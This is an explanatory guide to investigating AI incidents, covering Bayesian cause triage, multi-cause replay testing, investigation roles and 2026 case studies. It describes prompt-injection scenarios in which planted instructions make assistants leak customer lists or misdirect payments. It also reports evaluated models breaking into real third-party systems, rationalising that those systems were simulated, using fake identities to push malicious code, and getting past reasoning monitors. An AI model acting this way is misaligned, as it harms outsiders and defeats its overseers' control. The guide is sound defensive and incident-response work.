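Kumar and colleagues warn that such shares reflect how they collected the records and do not measure the risk of deploying an agent. The published figures run from 19% to the 95% that Brennen reports for older incidents, so a responder could find support for almost any starting point.

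### Why press counts are poor base rates for one operator

An operator needs to know what usually causes the incidents that reach its own response team, and databases built from press reports don't measure that. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how often people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. A database lists an incident only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that an AI system was involved, records it and tells someone, and the database then picks up the report. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral would meet all these conditions, but an assistant misfiling invoices for a month would probably fail several of them.

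Self-driving cars allow a rare check on incident counts drawn from the press, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the press-based AI Incident Database month by month and found a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the state had at least one collision in every month. Press coverage probably tracks faults inside a company's software no better, since outsiders seldom see them.

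The recorded incidents also involve a different mix of systems from the one most operators run. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, but a company that runs only an office assistant will have few such incidents. One entry can stand for many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Some entries described whole groups, so they estimated that the 12 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases.

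Press reports can get the cause wrong too. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Wang and colleagues found this case while checking 253 incident records against more detailed sources. They corrected 76 of the records, though usually they changed only a number, date or model name.

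The unreported incidents could change the picture completely. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends handling this kind of selection with bounds devised by the economist Charles Manski. If a share *q* of reported incidents is intentional and a fraction *u* of all incidents goes unreported, the true intentional share lies between

(1 − *u*) × *q* and (1 − *u*) × *q* + *u*.

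If half of the reported incidents are intentional and 90% of all incidents go unreported, the true share of intentional incidents could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It would be 5% if all the unreported incidents were unintentional, and 95% if they were all intentional.

The same paper advises researchers to get data directly from the organisations that run the systems. An operator already has that data in its closed incident tickets, though it may have too few to rely on alone. It can combine them with its first guess by treating the guess as a small number of past cases. Suppose a team starts with attack 0.10, misuse 0.15, spontaneous failure 0.60 and mixed 0.15, and gives this guess the weight of 20 incidents, or 2, 3, 12 and 3 cases. If its last 30 tickets contain 1 attack, 9 cases of misuse, 18 spontaneous failures and 2 mixed cases, the totals are 3, 12, 30 and 5 out of 50, so the new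 starting probabilities are 0.06, 0.24, 0.60 and 0.10. The team should first check how carefully staff investigated those incidents. If they closed every puzzling case as a spontaneous failure, the records will make attacks look rarer than they are.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, an office assistant emailed a customer list to an outside address. The probabilities here are illustrative. The team has no useful tickets, so it keeps its first guess. "Mixed" here means an outside adversary plus a flaw, such as a mail tool that accepts any recipient.

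The team first finds instructions from outside the company in the assistant's context. It puts the chance of finding them at 0.70 if the incident is an attack, allowing for an attacker who used a stolen password instead or removed the text afterwards. The chance is only 0.10 for misuse, since a dishonest employee would normally type the request, and 0.05 for a spontaneous failure, since an assistant that reads a lot of email will occasionally come across such text by coincidence. For a mixed cause, the team chooses 0.60.

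To update the probabilities, the team multiplies each starting figure by the matching likelihood:

- attack: 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070
- misuse: 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015
- spontaneous failure: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030
- mixed: 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.090

These add up to 0.205. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.34, 0.07, 0.15 and 0.44, which add up to 1.

The team then searches older logs and finds that the assistant had also sent lists to outsiders in sessions that never contained the text. A fault would produce this pattern, so the likelihood of the finding is 0.60 if the cause is a spontaneous failure. It is 0.40 for a mixed cause, because the flaw may sometimes do harm without the adversary's help. It is 0.20 for misuse and 0.10 for an attack.

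| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of finding outside instructions | After the first finding | Likelihood of the behaviour without the text | After both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Misuse | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Spontaneous failure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A team that considered only attack and failure would have been fairly sure of an attack after the first finding. After the second, it might have switched to failure and stopped looking for whoever wrote the text. A team that also considered a mixed cause would not have to choose between the two findings, because the first is evidence of the adversary and the second is evidence of the flaw.

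The calculation assumes that the two findings are independent given the cause. In an attack, for example, finding the text in one session must not change the probability that the team sees the behaviour in sessions without it. This can easily be false, because an attacker who planted one instruction may also have planted a differently worded copy in the assistant's memory, which would affect those other sessions. If that possibility raised the likelihood of the second finding in an attack from 0.10 to 0.30, the final probability of an attack would be 0.27 instead of 0.11.

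Counting the same evidence twice is a worse mistake. If an automated scanner and an analyst both report the same planted text, the team has one finding. Multiplying by the first set of likelihoods twice would cut the probability of a spontaneous failure from 0.15 to about 0.01.

### When to act on a probability

The team does not have to wait until one explanation is nearly certain. Suppose it is deciding whether to hunt for an intruder by checking keys, accounts and other documents for signs of an adversary. Let *p* be the probability that an outside adversary is involved, *F* the cost of a false alarm, meaning a hunt that finds nobody because nobody is there, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss if there is an adversary and the team does not hunt. As with pausing a run on an ambiguous alert, the hunt is worthwhile when

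*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm does 3 units of harm and a miss does 20, the threshold is 3/23, or about 0.13. Both the attack and the mixed explanation involve an outside adversary, so *p* is 0.11 + 0.56 = 0.67, far above the threshold. It was already 0.25 at the start, so with these figures the team should have begun a hunt before it found the text.

Each action has its own threshold and its own set of explanations that would justify it. The costs in the following table are also illustrative.

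| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Relevant probability | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt for an intruder | 3 | 20 | 0.13 | Attack or mixed, 0.67 | Yes |
| Investigate the model and its configuration | 2 | 10 | 0.17 | Spontaneous or mixed, 0.84 | Yes |
| Suspend the employee's account | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | Misuse, 0.05 | No |
| Tell the public that an attacker was responsible | 30 | 5 | 0.86 | Attack or mixed, 0.67 | No |

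The team can therefore start the intruder hunt and the model investigation together without contradicting itself. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because the mixed explanation counts towards both. A manager who asks "is it an attack or a bug?" and assigns staff only to the more likely one would drop one of two worthwhile investigations.

If the team has too few people for both, it can compare what each action would save on average, *p* × *M* − (1 − *p*) × *F*. The hunt would save about 12.5 units and the model investigation about 8.1, so the hunt should come first.

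The team can also use its thresholds to choose the next test, since a test is most useful when its result could change what the team does. Suppose the team replays the incident with harmless text in place of the outside instructions. It estimates that the probability of the behaviour becoming clearly rarer is 0.90 under attack, 0.20 under misuse, 0.10 under spontaneous failure and 0.80 under a mixed cause. If the behaviour becomes clearly rarer, the probability of an outside adversary rises to 0.94, which is high enough to justify the public statement. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.30, which is still high enough to justify the hunt. The team should therefore wait for the replay results before making the statement, but has no reason to delay the hunt.

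### Are the numbers just made up?

These probabilities are guesses, not measurements, and giving them to two decimal places can make them look more precise than they are. Writing them down is still useful because a responder who says "probably an attack" and starts hunting has also made assumptions about probabilities and the consequences of being wrong, and colleagues can't check those assumptions if they are unstated. The team can test its decision by varying the numbers within a range its members find believable and seeing whether the decision changes.

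In the table below, the low start uses initial probabilities of 0.02 for attack, 0.15 for misuse, 0.80 for spontaneous failure and 0.03 for mixed causes. The weaker evidence case halves the probability of finding the outside text if there is an adversary and doubles it if there is not.

| Assumptions | Outside adversary | Hunt (threshold 0.13)? | Fault in the system | Investigate (threshold 0.17)? | Most likely explanation |
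|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.67 | Yes | 0.84 | Yes | Mixed |
| Low start | 0.24 | Yes | 0.88 | Yes | Spontaneous failure |
| Weaker evidence | 0.34 | Yes | 0.85 | Yes | Spontaneous failure |
| Low start and weaker evidence | 0.07 | No | 0.89 | Yes | Spontaneous failure |

Changing either assumption changes the most likely explanation, so the ranking deserves little trust. The decision to hunt is more robust and changes only when both assumptions move against it. If the team keeps the original likelihoods and the same proportions within each group, the starting probability of an outside adversary could fall from 0.25 to about 0.024 before the hunt stopped being worthwhile. With the updated probability of an outside adversary at 0.67, the loss from a false alarm would have to be about 41 units instead of 3 to rule out the hunt.

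Sometimes a small change in the guesses will reverse the decision. The team should then say so, look for more evidence, and meanwhile prefer a step it can undo. The calculation also divides all the probability among the listed explanations, even if the true cause isn't one of them. That may be the case if the findings are unlikely under every listed explanation.

Operators can replace some of the guesses with measurements before an incident happens. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with a control that lacked only the cause blamed in the report. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with that cause present, and in at most 1% without it. In the rebuilt version of an incident where an agent entered a restricted area of an Australian health portal, the agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter in 14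 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. An operator that ran such tests on its own assistant would learn roughly how often an ordinary hazard leads to harm with no attacker present, but not how often attackers try.

### Writing the call down

The team then records its provisional call, so that people who join later can see what it knew and why it acted. A call for the office assistant might look like this.

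| Part of the call | Example |
|---|---|
| System and time | The company's office assistant. Second call, 16:30 |
| Observations | At 11:42 the assistant emailed a customer list to an outside address, and the mail server's log confirms it. A supplier's document in its context contained an instruction to forward customer records. In two older sessions without that document, the assistant also sent lists to outsiders |
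| Inferences | Someone wrote the instruction for an AI system to read. The mail tool's lack of a recipient limit contributed to the leak |
| Ranked explanations | Outside adversary plus a flaw, 0.56. Spontaneous failure, 0.28. Attack alone, 0.11. Misuse, 0.05 |
| Confidence | Low in the ranking, high that both investigations are worthwhile |
| Actions | Mail tool disabled. Intruder hunt and configuration review under way. No public statement about the cause |
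| Next test | 20 replays with the document and 20 with a harmless substitute |
| Review time | 20:30, or as soon as the replays finish |
| Facts that would reverse the call | The supplier shows that an employee wrote the sentence for human readers, which would point to a spontaneous failure. The older sessions turn out to have read a copy of the instruction from memory, which would point to an attack alone |

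Keeping observations separate from inferences matters most when someone passes the call to a colleague. A colleague who reads only "An attacker planted an instruction" can't tell which part to doubt. The inference about an attacker may turn out to be false, but the observation behind it, "The document contained an instruction to forward customer records", will remain true whatever the team learns later.

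Confidence needs a separate entry because the probabilities don't show how much evidence supports them. A team could assign 0.56 to an explanation after ten minutes or after three days of testing. The ten-minute figure may change a great deal by evening, and anyone relying on it should know that.

The facts that would reverse the call should be specific enough to check. For example, a phone call to the supplier could establish within minutes who wrote the sentence, but "new evidence" is too vague. Writing these facts down early, with a fixed review time, makes it harder for a team to cling to its first theory.

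The operator should add each new call below the old one instead of replacing it. Once it has established the cause, it can compare the outcome with the probabilities in each call. If explanations that its teams rated at about 0.7 are right only four times in ten, the teams are overconfident and should use more moderate likelihoods. Closed cases also improve the operator's own estimates of base rates.

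## When there is more than one cause

A team that records a cause as mixed has to name each cause. For the office assistant that emailed a customer list to an outside address, a useful entry would be "an outsider's planted instruction, plus a mail tool that accepts any recipient". Colleagues can check each part, find someone to fix it, and cross it out if it played no role. "Mixed, cause unclear" gives them nothing to check, and the team has already recorded its doubt as probabilities in the provisional call.

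### Would the harm have happened without it?

A factor belongs on the list of causes only if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. A planted instruction that the assistant read and ignored fails this test, however alarming it looks, and so does a weak password that nobody used.

Taken literally, the test counts too many things as causes, since the leak also would not have happened without electricity or a customer list. The team should keep only factors that departed from how the system was supposed to work, or that somebody could reasonably have changed. The test can also miss a real cause. If an attacker planted the same instruction in two documents, and one was enough to cause the leak, removing just one would not have prevented it, so neither appears to be a cause. The team then has to ask what would have happened if both had been removed.

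It helps to sort the factors that pass into triggers, underlying flaws and missing safeguards, because different people deal with them.

| Part | What it is | In the office assistant's case | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that set off the harm | The supplier's document, with its instruction to forward customer records | Security staff, who look for the author and for other copies |
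| Underlying flaw | A standing weakness that let the trigger do harm | The mail tool accepts any recipient | The engineers who maintain the tool |
| Missing safeguard | A check that would have stopped the harm once it was under way | Nobody had to approve mail to outside addresses | The manager who sets the approval rules |

An ordinary request or a server that shuts down at the wrong moment can trigger a failure without any hostile intent. If several flaws combine without an adversary, the failure is still spontaneous, but the team has to list and test the flaws in the same way.

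Investigators should describe a missing safeguard specifically enough that they can replay the incident with it switched on, for example "mail to new outside addresses needs approval" rather than "better monitoring". According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR also wants investigators of agent misbehaviour to answer questions such as which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

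### Testing two causes together

Replaying an incident with one factor changed can show that the factor contributed. To see how two factors combine, the team has to run all four combinations: neither factor changed, only the first changed, only the second changed, and both changed.

Suppose an accounts agent that pays a company's suppliers reads an email with a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details, and then sends money to a stranger. The agent could change the details because its account had administrator rights, although its job only required it to pay suppliers using the details on file. The team replays the incident 20 times for each combination of the two causes, with the hidden instruction present or removed and the administrator rights kept or removed. The results below are invented.

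| | Only the permissions the job needs | Excessive permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | 0 of 20 runs fail | 2 of 20 |
| Hostile email | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

If the email caused failures in 5% of runs and the permissions independently caused them in 10%, together they would cause failures in 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of runs, or about 3 in 20. The team saw failures in 14 of 20 runs. Most failures therefore come from the combination, in which the email supplies the wrong bank details and the permissions let the agent save them.

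Both factors also pass the necessity test, at least in practice. Under the conditions of the incident, replacing the email alone cuts the failures from 14 to 2, and narrowing the permissions alone cuts them to 1. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a difference as large as the first about once in 4,000 attempts and one as large as the second about once in 25,000. If neither factor ever prevents a failure, about 12 of the 14 failures needed the email, 13 needed the permissions, and at least 11 needed both. The agent can occasionally fail with only one of them, so neither is strictly necessary, but the original incident probably needed both.

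The result of a test depends on the configuration the team starts from. An engineer who adds the hostile email to a properly configured agent sees 1 failure instead of 0 and may conclude that the email is harmless. A security analyst who gives excessive permissions to an agent with a clean inbox sees 2 failures instead of 0, a difference that chance would produce about half the time, and may rule out the permissions as a cause. Because each tested only whether one factor could cause the harm alone, both could truthfully report that their factor made little difference, and the incident would remain unexplained.

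Each factor may also be enough by itself. The agent might then fail 14 times with both factors, 13 or 14 times with either one and never with neither, so undoing one at a time would barely change the failure rate. OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update may have worked like this. Testing every combination takes many more runs as factors are added. Four suspected changes have 16 combinations, which need 320 runs at 20 each. A quicker start is to undo all the changes, check that the behaviour disappears, and restore them one at a time.

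Either repair removes most of the accounts agent's failures, so a busy team may make one and close the case. If it only deletes the email, the agent still misdirects 2 payments in 20 without an adversary, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Whoever sent the email can also send a better one. If the team only narrows the permissions, the email still succeeds occasionally, nobody has looked for its author, and copies may be in the inboxes of other agents with wider permissions.

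Before closing the case, the team should make both repairs, trace the email back as far as it can, and run the repaired agent far more than 20 times.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Two sets of incidents from 2026 show how hard the test is to apply to real systems. One consists of break-ins by Claude during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents across six of them. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but there was a live connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, had noticed.

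The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. In four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing its malicious software package on the real internet would be unacceptable, then argued itself back to the view that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped after it recognised a real company.

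An incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's first search had missed, brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

No adversary took part, so these incidents were spontaneous failures with several causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes replays of the first three incidents with parts of the record changed. The replays allow a rough version of the necessity test.

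| Possible cause | What happens without it | Did the harm need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed internet connection | The models cannot reach any real organisation | Yes, in every run |
| False statement that there was no internet access | Anthropic thought a true statement might have changed the models' behaviour | Unclear |
| No stated limits on targets | After a firm note that access was prohibited, Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in every replay | Probably, in the Opus 4.7 runs |
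| No accepted way to give up | Given a command for ending an impossible task, the research model used it in every replay from the point where its target went down | Probably, in that incident |
| Safety filters switched off for testing | The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three | Yes, in those three |
| The model's own tendencies | At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them | Probably, in the Mythos 5 incident |

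The last row comes from replacing the model and keeping the situation the same. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because each replacement continued another model's work for a single turn. A newer model also wasn't always better. In the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back.

Some triggers were mundane. The research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It then found a route out and broke into a third party's machine. An investigator who read only the end of that transcript would see a determined intruder and miss that the command to quit had failed.

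Some of the safeguards were also not independent of the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Adding them as a repair would therefore have fixed less than it seemed to. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably.

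### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute's July incident is a partial comparison, because AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept its malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

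AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't complete them without going beyond the intended limits. But in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond those limits. AISI concludes that the misconfiguration "does not fully explain the behaviours". It may still have made them more common in other runs.

Open internet access alone was not enough to cause unsanctioned actions. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in 1 of 35. Five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

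These figures suggest that the choice of model mattered, but a controlled replay would be better evidence. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent had leaked its own account credentials for this purpose. The five other models may also have lacked the skill to get as far.

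The causes of the UK incident therefore include a hard task, open internet access, a lack of filters and live monitoring, and something about how the model pursued its goal. AISI had also never told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. It had thought this instruction unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend and respect limits.

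### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The company argued that the models had done what the exercise asked and had believed, wrongly but arguably reasonably, that the systems around them were simulated. If so, the main fix is to seal the test environment and write better prompts.

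Anthropic changed its position within six weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

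In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 often continued despite good evidence that its target was real, although the original explanation implies that a model would then stop. When researchers added signs of the real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without those signs.

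The model could also recognise the evidence. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result without the surrounding history, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that AISI ran on its own incident. The researchers restarted the agent just before the point where it had submitted the malicious code, using the summary of earlier work it had carried forward. They added up to 16 corrections stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the agent continue with simulated tools. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out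 of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The attack therefore does not seem to have required a mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for that belief. For example, it cited a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. They compiled 15 types of invalid justification from several models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

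Other findings support the operational reading. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. When researchers added to the latest tool result an unambiguous statement that the server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated alternative. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched the real company's system from about 69% to 23%. All the models were taking hacking tests, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise.

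The two sets of replays seem to conflict on whether clear information stops Mythos 5. Part of the difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic found that a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. AISI put its corrections in a summary, and the agent then worked for up to 50 turns. An operator who lists "the model was never told" as a cause should therefore test where the instruction goes and how long its effect lasts.

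When an incident has more than one cause, asking which one it was "closer to" is a poor question. Most of the accounts agent's 14 failures needed both the email and the permissions, so it would make no sense to ask which of the two they were closer to. In July, Anthropic gave too little weight to a cause that its later replays supported. Calling the incidents only alignment failures would be the opposite mistake, since a sealed network would have protected the victims whatever the model did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats alignment as an additional contributing cause and still says that test environments must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

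The cause assigned to an incident affects what the operator repairs. If the July reading had stood, Anthropic could have sealed the test environments and treated the model as sound, although customers and other testers might use it in settings with different weaknesses. Instead, the company addressed several causes. It introduced live monitors that can block an action and end the task, and it asked outside testers to isolate their environments, check that each exercise is solvable and state which targets are allowed. Anthropic also advises them to phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

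It is harder to tell whether developers have fixed the model's contribution to an incident. In 100 simulated scenarios based on the UK incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic hypothesises that its newer models improved because of changes in training, while AISI cannot rule out that they behaved better because they recognised a test of their alignment.

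A low rate can also reflect obstacles in the environment. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that the attack looked impractical, so the rate might rise in an easier environment. A team that replaces the model after an incident should therefore keep the other repairs in place, even if the new model passes every replay.

Most of this evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the model, so it had a reason to prefer an explanation centred on a misconfigured test environment. AISI had left internet access open, so it had a reason to blame the model instead. Both have published findings that count against themselves, which makes their accounts more credible, but they still chose which replays to run and how to grade them.

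METR has agreed to examine both cases. Its agreement with Anthropic gave it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks from September, and AISI was sharing its own transcripts in October. By early November METR had not published its findings on either case. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, relied solely on the company's August risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

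## Who investigates and who must be told

An incident with more than one cause needs investigators with different skills. When the accounts agent paid a stranger, a security analyst had to trace the hostile email and an engineer had to narrow the agent's permissions. In most organisations these people work in different departments, and the provisional call determines who starts first. The first investigator's notes then guide where the others search.

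### What each group looks for, and what it misses

If the team suspects an attack, it calls security staff, who try to find out how the adversary got in and whether they still have access. An outside forensic firm adds specialists and has less reason to protect the people who ran the system. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Police can obtain records from other companies and pursue suspects, which an operator cannot do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Contacting the FBI was reasonable given an unknown intruder, although no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

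Suspected misuse goes to the abuse team, which enforces the operator's terms of use, and to threat-intelligence analysts, who track criminal and state groups. A suspected spontaneous failure goes to the engineers who trained the model and to those who maintain the prompts, tools and permissions around it. An operator that rents its model has to reach the developer's training engineers because it has none of its own.

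| Group | Called first for | Looks for | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff and forensic firms | Attack | The way in, the stolen keys and what the intruder took | A model that did the same things without an intruder |
| Police | Attack or serious misuse | A suspect, and evidence that a court will accept | Faults that nobody intended |
| Abuse and threat-intelligence teams | Misuse | Linked accounts, cover stories and known groups | Planted text in an innocent customer's session |
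| Model and training engineers | Spontaneous failure | A training run or release that explains the behaviour | An adversary who has stopped, or text that has since disappeared |
| Product engineers | Spontaneous failure | Wrong settings, broken tools and excessive permissions | The model's own contribution, which they cannot repair |

The tendencies in the last column are likely but have not been measured. Two of the 2026 incidents fit them. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a network alert to one of the company's own tests and advised that the test could continue. Anthropic at first attributed its models' break-ins mainly to a faulty test set-up.

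For the office assistant that leaked a customer list, an outside attack and a system fault were both likely, so security staff and product engineers should start investigating together. Misuse was unlikely, so for now human resources only needs to preserve the employee's records.

### Secrecy, privilege and blame

Security investigators usually restrict who knows about an incident, because an intruder may be reading the company's chat, and an employee under suspicion may delete files if colleagues discuss the case openly. Engineers looking for a fault instead ask everyone who touched the system what they changed, and they get honest answers when nobody expects to be punished. An engineer who wonders whether they are a suspect will volunteer less, and may not mention the emergency fix from last week that would explain the failure.

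Legal privilege can also restrict who sees the findings. In many countries, it protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from disclosure in court. A company that expects a lawsuit may therefore have its lawyers hire the forensic firm and receive its report. Circulating the report widely can weaken the claim to privilege, so the engineers who have to repair the system may get a short summary or nothing. Lawyers may also discourage staff from writing down guesses about the cause, although colleagues need the reasons for a provisional call to check it.

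Part of this conflict is avoidable. Legal privilege generally covers advice and communications, not the underlying facts, so the logs, timeline and replay results can usually stay in a record that both teams read. The lawyers' view of who is liable belongs in a separate file, as do suspicions about a named employee. The rules vary by country, and an operator should agree on the division with its lawyers before an incident.

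### One lead and one evidence store

An organisation can appoint one incident lead and have security staff and engineers investigate in parallel, so that it doesn't have to choose between them. The lead keeps the provisional call up to date, sets the review times and settles disputes, such as when an engineer wants to restart a server before an analyst has copied it.

Both teams should work from the same evidence store, which should hold read-only copies of the logs, prompts, documents and test results and record who collected each item. One team's finding often changes what the other should do. For example, if the engineers discover that the assistant also leaked lists in sessions without the suspicious document, the security staff need to search the assistant's memory for a second copy of the instruction. With separate stores, they might not hear about those sessions until days later. It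 also helps to have someone from one team argue for the other team's explanation at each review.

Investigating both possibilities at once takes more people, and a small company may have one administrator for both its security and its AI systems. That person can investigate the possibilities in turn, but someone else should review the judgment before the company acts on it publicly.

OpenAI's August 2026 plan partly matches this arrangement. The company concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit established safety or security categories, and that recognising such cases can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of a model's training). It is adding a misalignment escalation and response protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff will escalate according to severity when a model tries to get around a boundary, coordinates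 with other agents or runs without permission, or circumvents a third party's security controls. An automated monitor or an employee can start the escalation.

These triggers suit triage because they describe what the model did. A responder can see that agents in separate runs are exchanging messages even without knowing whether an intruder set them up to do it. However, OpenAI described the protocol as a future plan and was still developing the severity levels, so its value in a live incident is unproven. An internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the work.

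The protocol will also specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve restoration. OpenAI did not say which role would make each decision. One workable allocation follows.

| Decision | Who may take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or isolate the system | Any on-call responder | Waiting for approval can cost more than a needless pause |
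| End a run or withdraw a model | The incident lead or a named deputy | It is hard to undo and may destroy evidence |
| Warn affected outsiders | The incident lead, after a quick word with a lawyer | They may need to change passwords before anyone knows the cause |
| Blame someone in public | A senior executive, on the lead's advice | A false accusation is hard to withdraw |
| Restore the system | The incident lead, once security staff and engineers both agree | Either team may know of a cause that the other has missed |

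An operator should let many people stop a system but only a few restart it. The manager whose project loses money during a pause should not be the only person who can order one. If suddenly stopping a service would endanger people, the operator can allow the on-call responder to disable only particular tools.

Whoever has the authority to stop a model also needs a working way to stop it. OpenAI is developing tools that find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. An operator that rents a model can usually cut only its own connection to the model, so the lead should also know whom to call at the developer.

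### Japan's approach

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), observes that staff often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and discover the AI's role only when they analyse the cause. This supports Nimura's argument for a single process. The institute wants executives such as the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer to lead preparations for incidents.

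The book combines Nimura's two tests of readiness, observability and controllability, into four situations. A system that a team can neither observe nor control is unmanaged. With observability alone, staff can recognise an anomaly but cannot intervene. With control but little visibility, they cannot identify the cause and tend to shut down too much. With both, they can isolate the faulty part and keep the rest running. An operator can assess itself this way before any incident, and the result indicates whether to spend money on logs or on switches.

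Three hypothetical cases in the book show problems that one company's incident lead cannot fix alone. In one, a production-planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is normal, the provider describes the command as unexpected, and the company using the agent never learns the cause. In another, mislabelled training data leads an assistant to give wrong business instructions. The developer again sees no problem with its model, and the firm that adapted it has no training logs. The customer gets much the same answers from its suppliers in both cases, although the first is an attack and the second a spontaneous failure.

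Parallel teams inside the customer's company would not have helped, because the missing evidence was outside the company. The AI Safety Institute proposes shared records of each system's components and their origins, a common response protocol and an early-warning network between organisations. Until those exist, an operator can put some similar measures in its contracts, such as a named contact at each supplier and a right to the relevant logs.

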